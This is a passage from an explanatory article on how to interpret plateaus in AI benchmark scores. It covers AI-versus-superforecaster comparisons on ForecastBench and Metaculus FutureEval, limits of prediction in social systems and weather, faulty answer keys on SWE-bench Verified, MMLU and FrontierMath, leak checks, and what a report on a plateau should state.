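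In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected to the announcement, mainly on the grounds that AI systems keep improving while the human score is two years old. The institute itself listed this as a caveat, and the adjustment that links the two sets of questions does become less reliable over time. Good Judgment also claims that the superforecasters worked "largely alone", which seems exaggerated, since Karger and colleagues included a group stage. It also objects that answering some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, mainly requires looking up data.

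A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* warned that if developers keep entering new systems, one will eventually pass the human score by luck. Something like this may have happened in the spring. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March, but only one still was in April, after more questions had resolved.

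The published human score can also change without any new forecasts. Dominus found that the superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their performance relative to the market had not changed. The index depends on the average difficulty of the whole question pool, which had risen. Anyone who quotes a Brier Index should give the date, or quote the difference from the market instead.

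The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Without fresh human forecasts on the same questions, ForecastBench supports at most the claim that the best systems roughly match the superforecaster median.

### What seeing the market price is worth

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. In the 2024 results, seeing this price improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on market questions from 0.133 to 0.107 (lower is better). Some models did little more than repeat the price. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it had seen, and the two were identical on 26 of 122 questions.

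Dominus therefore proposes a different reference level, the score from copying the price, which was 70.9 on the Brier Index in August 2026. ForecastBench's own basic models had a median score of 51.5 without the price, close to the 50 from always forecasting 50%. Their median was 68.1 when they were given the price, but on average they would have scored higher by submitting it unchanged.

The superforecasters scored 4.7 points above the copier, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 points above it. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and some mentioned them in their explanations. Neither result shows how well these forecasters would do on questions that no market covers.

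Dominus found that 442 of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved market questions did significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The uncorrected p-values were 0.004 for Cassi's system and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had named them before the analysis. That argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom Karger and colleagues chose as the reference in 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out because it ranked first on much of the same data.

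### Other live forecasting tests

Metaculus avoids the copying problem by hiding people's forecasts from the AI systems (bots) and favouring questions that other sites don't cover. In each season of its FutureEval tournament, ten professional forecasters answer about 100 of the same questions as the bots. Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and does the same for the ten best bots, which it picks using other questions. The score compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bot team typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did (e^−0.20 = 0.82).

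The figures up to spring come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the latest from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
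| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6, inferred from p = 0.935 |

The bots have closed much of the gap since 2025. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but its wider interval makes it weaker evidence that the teams are equal. If the true gap were 1.25 points and scores varied as much as in spring, Metaculus would need about 1,650 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

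Comparing individuals gave a different result from comparing teams. In spring, nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot, even though the professional and bot teams scored almost the same. In summer, only four professionals did. Combining forecasts helps bots, but adding more bots doesn't always help. In spring, Metaculus found that the top bot scored −4.5 alone, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, presumably because the many weak bots had too much influence on the median.

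Results from the Metaculus Cup, an open contest for both people and bots, are better for AI. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a bot was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the bots. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concluded in November that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. "Equal" is a fair reading of the evidence for teams, but neither ForecastBench nor FutureEval can support "beat". Alexander also notes that researchers still need to test conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

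Earlier claims of parity mostly relied on backtests, in which a system forecasts events that have already happened. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) claimed that its system was indistinguishable from superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, lists a backtest with scores of 0.108 for the AI system and 0.111 for the superforecaster median. In that backtest, 1.65% of the search results contained leaked information. A single article about the outcome can make a hard question trivial. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends collecting predictions before the events whenever possible.

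Live tests can still be too small. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, compared published scores from other tests and concluded that its own 50-round evaluation would have only marginal statistical power.

### Bounding the optimum without knowing it

Two forecasters who disagree can show that there is room for improvement. For any two forecasts f and g, the Brier score of their average is the average of their Brier scores minus a quarter of (f − g)². Suppose an AI system and a superforecaster team both score 0.080 on a large set of questions, and their forecasts differ by a root mean square of 0.10 (10 percentage points). Their average forecast then scores 0.080 − 0.0025 = 0.0775. Sampling error aside, the optimal score for someone with access to both forecasts is therefore 0.0775 or lower.

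This gives a limit in one direction only, because two forecasters who agree may both be far from the optimum, as the jet taggers were. To find out how much forecasts could still improve, researchers have to study how the events come about.

### How predictable is success on Twitter?

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how many times people would repost a link on Twitter. They had 852 million tweets by 51 million users from February 2015. They trained models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last week.

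Their measure was R², the share of the variance in outcomes that the predictions explain. For a calibrated forecaster of yes-or-no events, R² is the resolution divided by the uncertainty, which is 0.09/0.25 = 36% in the earlier example.

| Information given to the model | R² |
|---|---|
| Content of the link, including its past success | Under 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as number of followers | About 0.2 |
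| The same, plus the user's past success | 0.42 |
| The same, for tweets with complete information | 0.48 |

Adding more information barely improved on 0.48, and the user's past success alone did almost as well. Martin and colleagues inferred that much of the remaining variation was due to chance.

They then simulated reposting on an artificial network of 7 million users, where they knew all the initial conditions. Each post had an infectiousness, the average number of further reposts that each repost causes. They ran 8 billion simulated cascades, including 1,000 for each combination of user and infectiousness. Any differences between those 1,000 runs were due to chance alone.

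When all posts were equally infectious, at a level that matched Twitter, the highest possible R² was about 0.93. When infectiousness varied by just 15% between posts, this maximum fell to 0.60, probably because a few highly infectious posts have very unpredictable results. Errors in estimating infectiousness also lowered R², which in one version fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error rose from 20% to 30%.

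The simulation shows that chance alone could leave a large share of the variance unexplained, even for a perfect predictor. But the simulated ceiling depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can check precisely, so it doesn't establish that 0.48 is near the limit for Twitter. The plateau in the real data is also weak evidence of a limit there, because the models used only a link's website, category, topic and similar details, whereas a current language model could read the post and the article.

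The ceiling also depends on when someone makes the prediction. Martin and colleagues used only information available before a post went out. A forecaster who sees how many people repost it in the first hour can do much better, because some of the chance events that affect its spread, such as an influential user seeing it, have already happened. Similarly, a film's opening weekend helps to predict its total earnings.

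### Predicting how children's lives turn out

In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 research teams received data on 4,242 American families, with almost 13,000 variables collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had been laid off. Matthew Salganik and many co-authors published the results in 2020.

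The best predictions had an R² of about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. Having 160 teams makes it less likely that a poor choice of method explains the low scores, although all the teams learned from the same few thousand families.

These scores reflect the limits of the challenge's survey data more than the limits of prediction, so they do not measure how much of life is chance. The data could not include anything that happened after age nine, and surveys miss a lot even before that. If a teenager's grades fell because of a death in the family a month earlier, a relative could have predicted the fall, but no team had that information. Separating the two limits would require adding new information about the same families and measuring how much the predictions improve.

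### The two-week limit of weather prediction

Weather differs from both of these cases because its governing equations are deterministic. With the exact state of the atmosphere and unlimited computation, forecasters could in principle predict the weather far ahead. But they never know the exact state, and small errors in their estimate of it grow over time.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that better measurements would bring smaller and smaller gains, because errors grow faster at smaller scales. Under a standard theory of turbulence, each time forecasters halve the smallest scale they can observe, they extend the forecast by only 63% as much as the previous halving did. If one halving adds a day, that halving and all later ones together add 1/(1 − 0.63) = 2.7 days. This kind of reasoning led to the common estimate that forecasts of day-to-day weather can't be useful beyond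 about two weeks.

Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim challenged that estimate in 2025 using GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model trained on past data. They repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions of forecasts for 2020 to make the forecasts match the weather that followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments relied on knowing what happened later. The forecasts suggest that good enough starting conditions could extend GraphCast's range, but some of the adjustments may have compensated for flaws in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to another learned model, Pangu-Weather, the largest reduction in error was 21%, at four days.

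Such models may also be unable to test the limit. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig added very small errors to Pangu-Weather's starting conditions, and the errors grew much more slowly than they do in a detailed physical simulation. A model without that rapid growth will make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. A stronger test would run a detailed physical model from the adjusted starting conditions and check whether it also stays accurate for 30 days.

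## Deciding what a plateau represents and reporting it

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks. In the six months before February 2026, the best score on it rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. It audited 27.6% of the tasks, all of which models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If a perfect programmer failed all of them, the answer-key ceiling would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score. OpenAI also found that models had trained on some of the solutions, so part of the 80.9% may have come from memorization.

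Deciding what a plateau represents takes several checks. It makes sense to begin with the ones that require the least effort, because their results affect how to read the others.

### Start with the scale and the misses

A plateau at the scale maximum needs no further explanation, and only a harder test can then distinguish the best models. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), and Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated.

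A surprisingly low score may come from the scoring software. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), one model ranked last because it answered fewer than a third of the questions in the requested format, although its knowledge was similar to that of models ranked above it.

If the score has stopped well short of the maximum, the next step is to check the missed questions by hand. If most of them are faulty, that suggests errors in the answer key are limiting the score. If they are sound and have clear answers, that suggests a weakness in the models. If the inputs didn't contain enough information to determine the answers, the score may be near the optimum.

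Suppose a model scores 92% on a 500-question test, and reviewers find that 32 of its 40 misses come from faulty questions. If a perfect solver would lose those 32 marks and no others, the ceiling is 468/500 = 93.6%. This figure is provisional because the model may have matched the answer key on faulty questions that nobody has checked. The reviewers check a random 100 of the 460 questions marked correct and find two more faulty ones, which suggests about 9 faulty questions among the 460 and 41 in the whole test. The ceiling also depends on g, the share of faulty questions on which a perfect solver would match the key.

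| Faulty questions | Ceiling if g = 0 | Ceiling if g = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 32, from the misses alone | 93.6% | 95.2% |
| 41, with the estimate for the hits | 91.8% | 93.8% |

A ceiling of 91.8% would be lower than the model's own score, which is possible because the model matched the key on about nine faulty questions. The sample of hits is small, so the 95% interval for the number of faulty questions among the hits runs from 1 to 32. With that range and g between 0 and 1/4, the ceiling could be anywhere from 87% to 95%.

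The model's rate of genuine errors is much more stable. It missed 8 of about 459 sound questions, or 1.7%. Without the check on answers marked correct, the figure would have been 8 of 468, also 1.7%.

### Compare the wrong answers of unrelated models

An answer key is suspect when models from different developers all agree on a different answer. Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. Yue and Vance settled 63 of these, and found that the key was wrong in all 63 and the models were right in 61. For one question, the keyed answer was that importing a Chinese-made entertainment system lowers both US net exports and GDP. The models answered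 that GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it takes from net exports.

Unanimity misses many faults, though. MMLU-Redux, the expert recheck of MMLU, had already corrected 85 keys among these questions. All twelve models had agreed on an answer other than the original key for only 34 of them, so a check based on unanimity would have missed the other 60%.

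Questions that every model fails are also a mixture of flawed questions and, probably, real failures. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 audit questions from four medical tests without seeing other models' answers. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the answer key, then tried to reject each objection. Objections survived for 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models had missed, and for none of a sample of 60 that all twelve had solved. Only 18 of those 65 questions had a key that was simply wrong. Most of the others were ambiguous or had a second defensible answer. The audit found nothing wrong with the remaining 42 questions, so many of the shared failures were probably real. No clinician has confirmed these judgements.

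Models share mistakes because they learn from similar data. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), when two image models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. Shuffling the answers between questions reduced this to about 27%, so chance explains little of the agreement. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes a hand-check of three GPQA Diamond questions. Only one had independent evidence that its answer key was wrong, while another was ambiguous and the third listed one of its wrong options twice.

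One way to test a unanimous answer is to present evidence against it. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) did this on three medical tests where between 13% and 22% of unanimous answers were wrong. Between 14% and 26.5% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. A change is therefore a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, but at least 73% of the wrong answers stayed the same.

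The type of question matters too. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) looked at a large set of questions about photographs, each answered by ten people, and counted an official answer as disputed if four or fewer of them had given it.

| Type of question | Disputed, all questions | Disputed, questions that every model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.2% | 1% |
| Number | 20% | 52% |
| Other | 34% | 79% |

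One official answer was "london traveler", which three people had given, while the models answered "tourist". When every model fails an open question like this, that is a strong reason to suspect the answer key, but this is mostly not true of yes-or-no questions, at least by this measure.

Missing information can also cause shared failures. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on 305 closed questions and found only five that every model got wrong. Some of the hardest questions depended on a legal text that the prompt didn't include or on a court ruling from after the models' training. Otherwise, the models mostly failed on different questions. This may be only weak evidence that better models could score higher, because if the questions had four options each, 15 random guessers would also leave only about 1% of them unsolved (0.75¹⁵).

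### Add computation, attempts or information

If a score rises when the same model gets more computation, the old score was not a limit of the test. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research mathematics, gave GPT-6 Astra ten problems in October. Astra alone solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a more elaborate system built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. With only ten problems, some of the difference could be luck, but each problem was solved by at least one system, so none was too hard for AI.

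A score that doesn't change is harder to interpret. The answer key may be wrong, the inputs may lack information needed to answer, or the model may have a weakness that thinking for longer doesn't fix, as with the vision tasks in Humanity's First Exam.

Repeated attempts work well as a check when guessing almost never succeeds. They are nearly useless on a four-option multiple-choice test, because ten random guesses at a question include the right answer 94% of the time.

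Testers should also try giving the model more information, such as the missing legal text. If the score rises, the lack of that information was limiting it. But the model may not have made full use of the original inputs either, so the best possible score with them could still have been higher than the one it got.

### Compare with people, question by question

A question that most people get right and most models get wrong is probably sound, so it shows a weakness in the models. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) allows this comparison for 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, which all have official error rates. If people and models both fail, the question may be hard or faulty, and someone has to check the answer key. If they also choose the same wrong answer, the models may have learned a human misconception.

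A fair comparison of human and AI scores requires the same number of attempts. The combined human score of about 35% on FrontierMath reflects the equivalent of eight attempts, one by each team. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* estimates a human score of 20% to 30% for a fair comparison with one attempt.

### Check for leaked answers

Leaked answers raise scores, so they can hide a ceiling or lift a model above it. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested models' familiarity with questions by showing them only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed one question in four. Models were also 6 to 9 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct.

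Higher accuracy on questions that a model can reconstruct from their answer options may not be evidence of a leak, because some questions may be both easy to answer and easy to infer from their options. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared models on the same question, those that could reconstruct it did not do measurably better than the others (odds ratio 1.07, p = 0.43). Comparing scores with those on newly written questions tests for a leak more directly.

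### Signs of each kind of ceiling

| What the plateau marks | Remaining errors | Unrelated models | What would raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale maximum | Almost none | Nearly always right | Nothing |
| Answer-key ceiling | Mostly on faulty questions | Often agree on an answer that experts prefer to the key | Correcting the key |
| Human level, learned from people's labels | On sound questions that most people also get wrong | Repeat the common human mistake | Training on verified answers or outcomes |
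| Optimum | On outcomes that the inputs didn't settle | Give similar probabilities, and combining them doesn't help | Only more information |
| Limit of present methods | On sound questions, some of them easy for people | May share mistakes or fail on different questions | A better method, sometimes more computation |

Several rows can apply at once, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. The signs that a plateau is optimal are the weakest, because models can agree with one another and still be far below the optimum, as the jet taggers were.

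### A calibrated model stuck at 78%

If a well-calibrated model's accuracy on a yes-or-no prediction task stops at 78%, its errors on the remaining 22% are not necessarily due to chance.

But suppose "yes" turns out to be right on 78% of the questions. A forecaster who knows only this base rate, and says 78% every time, is perfectly calibrated and also has an accuracy of 78%. Now suppose the inputs show that three-quarters of the events have a 96% chance of happening and the rest a 24% chance. The base rate is still 0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.24 = 78%. The best possible accuracy, however, is

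0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.76 = 91%.

The best possible Brier score is 0.074, and the base-rate forecaster gets 0.172. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so calibration can't tell them apart.

Calibration only tests the average over questions that received the same probability, so some of those events may be much more likely than others. Testers can look for a feature that separates them. For example, suppose a model gives a 78% probability of "yes" on each of 1,000 questions about whether a company will meet a target, and half the questions are about large companies. If 90% of the large companies succeed and 66% of the small ones do, the gap of 24 points is almost ten times its standard error (2.5 points), and the model could have improved its forecasts by using company size. Forecasting 90% for large companies and 66% for small ones would lower the Brier score on these questions by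 0.12² = 0.014, but accuracy would stay at 78% because "yes" is the better guess for both groups.

If a long search with varied models finds no such feature, the plateau is more likely to be an optimum. The failed search doesn't prove this, because someone may still find a useful feature later.

### How much of FrontierMath was within reach in 2025?

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) is a rare attempt to estimate the limit of present methods. It covers the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. The best score on a single run was 29%, but a model that solves a problem once in many tries may only need to become more reliable to solve it consistently. Epoch AI therefore ran GPT-5 on the whole set 32 times and counted the problems it solved at least once.

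| Number of runs | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling the runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

Each doubling added about one point less than the one before. If that continued, the next doubling would add 0.5 points and later ones nothing, so Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5's score would level off below 50%.

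Epoch AI then pooled these runs with its records for other models and found that at least one model had solved 165 problems (57%). Models from different developers mostly solved the same ones. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other model had, whereas ChatGPT Agent solved 14, probably because it could search the web. To estimate the limit, Epoch AI added 7 percentage points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and 6 more for all the other models, for a total of 70%. Allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that about 20% were sound but beyond the models of the time.

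Epoch AI called the last steps guesswork. As a check, it gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten unsolved problems, and every try failed. This rules out frequent successes but not rare ones. In Epoch AI's example, a model that gets each of a problem's ten steps right half the time would solve it once in 1,024 tries on average. If all ten problems were like this, all 1,000 tries would fail 38% of the time.

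Errors in the answer key were a larger problem. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI released a new version that corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1-3 and removed five, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Those 128 problems make up 43% of the original 300, far more than the 10% allowance.

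If no correct solution could match the answer key on a third of the problems, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only 67%. A limit "below 70%" could then have come largely from errors in the answer key. The size of this effect depends on how many of the 125 unsolved problems were faulty, and rerunning the 2025 models on the corrected versions would help to settle this. The models were probably better than the estimate implied.

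Later models have solved every problem in Tier 4, which is harder than the tiers in the estimate. That doesn't contradict a claim about the models of October 2025, but it shows how quickly a limit of present methods can become outdated. Epoch AI's distinction between two kinds of progress is still useful. A score can rise because a model has become more consistent, reliably solving problems that some model had solved before, or because its abilities have grown and it solves problems that no earlier model had solved.

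### Fitting an upper limit to a trend

Forecasters sometimes fit an S-shaped curve to a benchmark's scores over time and read the ceiling from the fit. The usual curve is

score = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where t is the date, k is the speed of progress, t₀ is the midpoint and L is the upper limit. Here are two such curves for an invented benchmark on which the best score has reached 50% after four years.

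| Year | Curve with a limit of 100% | Curve with a limit of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2% | 13.8% |
| 2 | 23.1% | 23.6% |
| 3 | 35.4% | 36.3% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 49.3% |
| 6 | 76.9% | 66.7% |
| 7 | 85.8% | 70.7% |

The curves differ by less than a point in each of the first four years. On a test with 300 questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of 2.9 points, so the data are consistent with a limit of either 75% or 100%. Curve fitting helps estimate the limit only after the scores have clearly begun to level off, and by then it is easier to study the ceiling by checking the wrong answers.

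Even a well-fitted limit reflects how methods improved during a particular period. OpenAI's loss on code barely changed for almost three years and then fell sharply. A curve fitted just before the fall would have given the wrong limit, with a misleadingly narrow confidence interval because the data were so flat.

### Does learning from people hold a model at human level?

Some researchers expect a plateau near human level wherever people supply the training data. Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, presents a theory of such an error floor. It makes three main assumptions:

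1. Everything the model learns about the true answers comes through human signals, such as labels or ratings.
2. With enough data, the model fits those signals as well as possible.
3. The best predictor of the human signals is not the best predictor of the truth.

The size of the floor is then

γ = (true error of the best predictor of human signals) − (lowest possible true error),

and no amount of data or computation removes it. The proof is short. The model converges on the best predictor of human signals, and by assumption that predictor is wrong too often by at least γ.

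The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the third assumption, and whether that holds depends on the kind of mistakes people make. Suppose that on 95% of yes-or-no questions each annotator is right 80% of the time, with random errors, and that on the other 5% a common misconception reduces this to 30%. The average annotator is right 77.5% of the time, while a model that learns to give the majority answer is right 95% of the time. The model's error rate has a floor of 5%, but this is far below the annotators' average of 22.5%. Without the misconception there would be no floor. Rodriguez Dominguez lists random annotation noise as one of the floor's three sources, alongside distorted preferences and the limits of language, but with unlimited data random noise of this kind averages out.

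One of the supporting theorems is wrong as stated. The theorem is that if human ratings are more biased for some behaviours than for others, the highest-rated behaviour must be worse than the best. But if a good answer is worth 1 and a bad one 0, and people rate them at 1.5 and 0, the bias is uneven and the good answer still gets the higher rating.

Evidence from chess suggests that a model can outperform the people it learns to imitate. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on transcripts of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They proved that low-temperature sampling can enable this. The model plays move i with a probability proportional to pᵢ^(1/T), where pᵢ is the probability it learned for that move and T is the temperature, so lowering T makes it play its most likely moves more often.

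Suppose half the players find the best move in a position, and the rest split evenly between two blunders. At T = 1 the model copies these frequencies and plays the best move 50% of the time. At T = 0.5 it plays the best move 67% of the time, and as T approaches zero it almost always does. The players' separate mistakes cancel out, much as they do in a majority vote. But if 60% of the players make the same blunder, the model plays that blunder nearly every time at a low temperature.

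The chess result is compatible with the theory because the most popular move is often the best one, and in those positions the third assumption fails. Mistakes that most people share limit the model, and that limit can be well above or below the level of the best individual. The floor also disappears if the model gets enough information from outside the human signals, as Rodriguez Dominguez accepts. The model could get this information by running a program, searching for documents, or playing a game against itself.

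Testers can check whether human labels explain a plateau by collecting verified answers for a sample of questions and comparing the model's mistakes with those in the majority's labels. If the model repeats most of the majority's mistakes, better labels should help. If the model is scored only against human labels, the plateau may be the best possible score for predicting what people will say.

### Correcting a score for chance and the ceiling

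The corrected score from the lamp example, (score − chance) / (ceiling − chance), puts chance at 0% and the ceiling at 100%. The ceiling can be either the answer-key ceiling or the optimum, and the report has to state which. For log loss or the Brier score, where lower is better, the equivalent is (baseline loss − loss) / (baseline loss − best possible loss). In the 78% example, the base-rate forecaster's Brier score was 0.172 and the best possible was 0.074, so a model with a Brier score of 0.100 has a corrected score of 73%.

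When scores are near a ceiling, small errors in estimating that ceiling matter a great deal. Suppose a new model raises the best score on a four-option test from 90% to 93%. This table shows the result for three possible ceilings, counting the gap between score and ceiling as genuine errors.

| Ceiling | Corrected scores | Genuine errors (points) | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 94.2% to 98.6% | 4 to 1 | Fourfold |
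| 96% | 91.5% to 95.8% | 6 to 3 | Twofold |
| 98% | 89.0% to 93.2% | 8 to 5 | 1.6-fold |

The corrected score rises by about 4 points in every row, but errors fall by a factor of 1.6 to 4. A developer could choose the lowest plausible ceiling to make the reduction look larger, so any claimed reduction in errors should be reported with the range across plausible ceilings.

The gap to the ceiling also understates a model's genuine errors when the model reproduces mistakes in the answer key. On the earlier test, with 8% faulty questions and a ceiling of 94%, a model that matches the key on half of the faulty questions gets 4 points from them. If it scores 93%, it has earned 89 of the 92 points available on sound questions, so it has lost 3 points to genuine errors, although the gap is only 1 point. The error rate on sound questions is therefore the better measure where item-by-item results exist.

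Corrected scores above 100% should stay as they are, since they can indicate a leak or a ceiling estimate that is too low.

### What a report should state

Missing details often prevent outsiders from judging a benchmark at all. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced eight new reviews of benchmarks by Epoch AI. It rated one as verified and three as flawed, and four did not come with enough information for a verdict. A report on a plateau should give:

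- **The test:** its version, date and number of questions, and any that the testers left out. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses only 484 of the 500 tasks, for example, so its scores may differ slightly from those on the full set.
- **The score:** the raw figure, its uncertainty, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the share of answers that the software couldn't read.
- **The conditions:** which inputs, tools, attempts and computation the model had, and the same for any people in the comparison.
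- **The reference levels:** the chance level, and the ceiling as a range, with the method behind it.
- **The audit:** how many misses and hits reviewers checked, who they were, what they saw before deciding, and what value of g they assumed.
- **The size of the noise in the key:** OpenTWBench compared the keys of exam questions that recur in different years and found 99.91% agreement, so differences of less than about 0.1 points mean little. The true noise may be greater, since a mistake repeated every year counts as agreement.
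- **Leaks:** which checks the testers made, including results on new questions.
- **The diagnosis:** the most likely cause of the plateau, and the causes that the evidence doesn't rule out.

For the invented 500-question test, a short version could read: "The model got 460 of 500 questions right (92%). Reviewers judged 32 of the 40 questions it missed to be faulty, along with 2 of 100 randomly chosen questions it got right. The answer-key ceiling is probably about 92% to 94%, but it could be anywhere from 87% to 95% because the random sample was small. The model missed eight of the sound questions, an error rate of about 1.7%. We have not tested it on new questions, so we can't rule out leaked answers."
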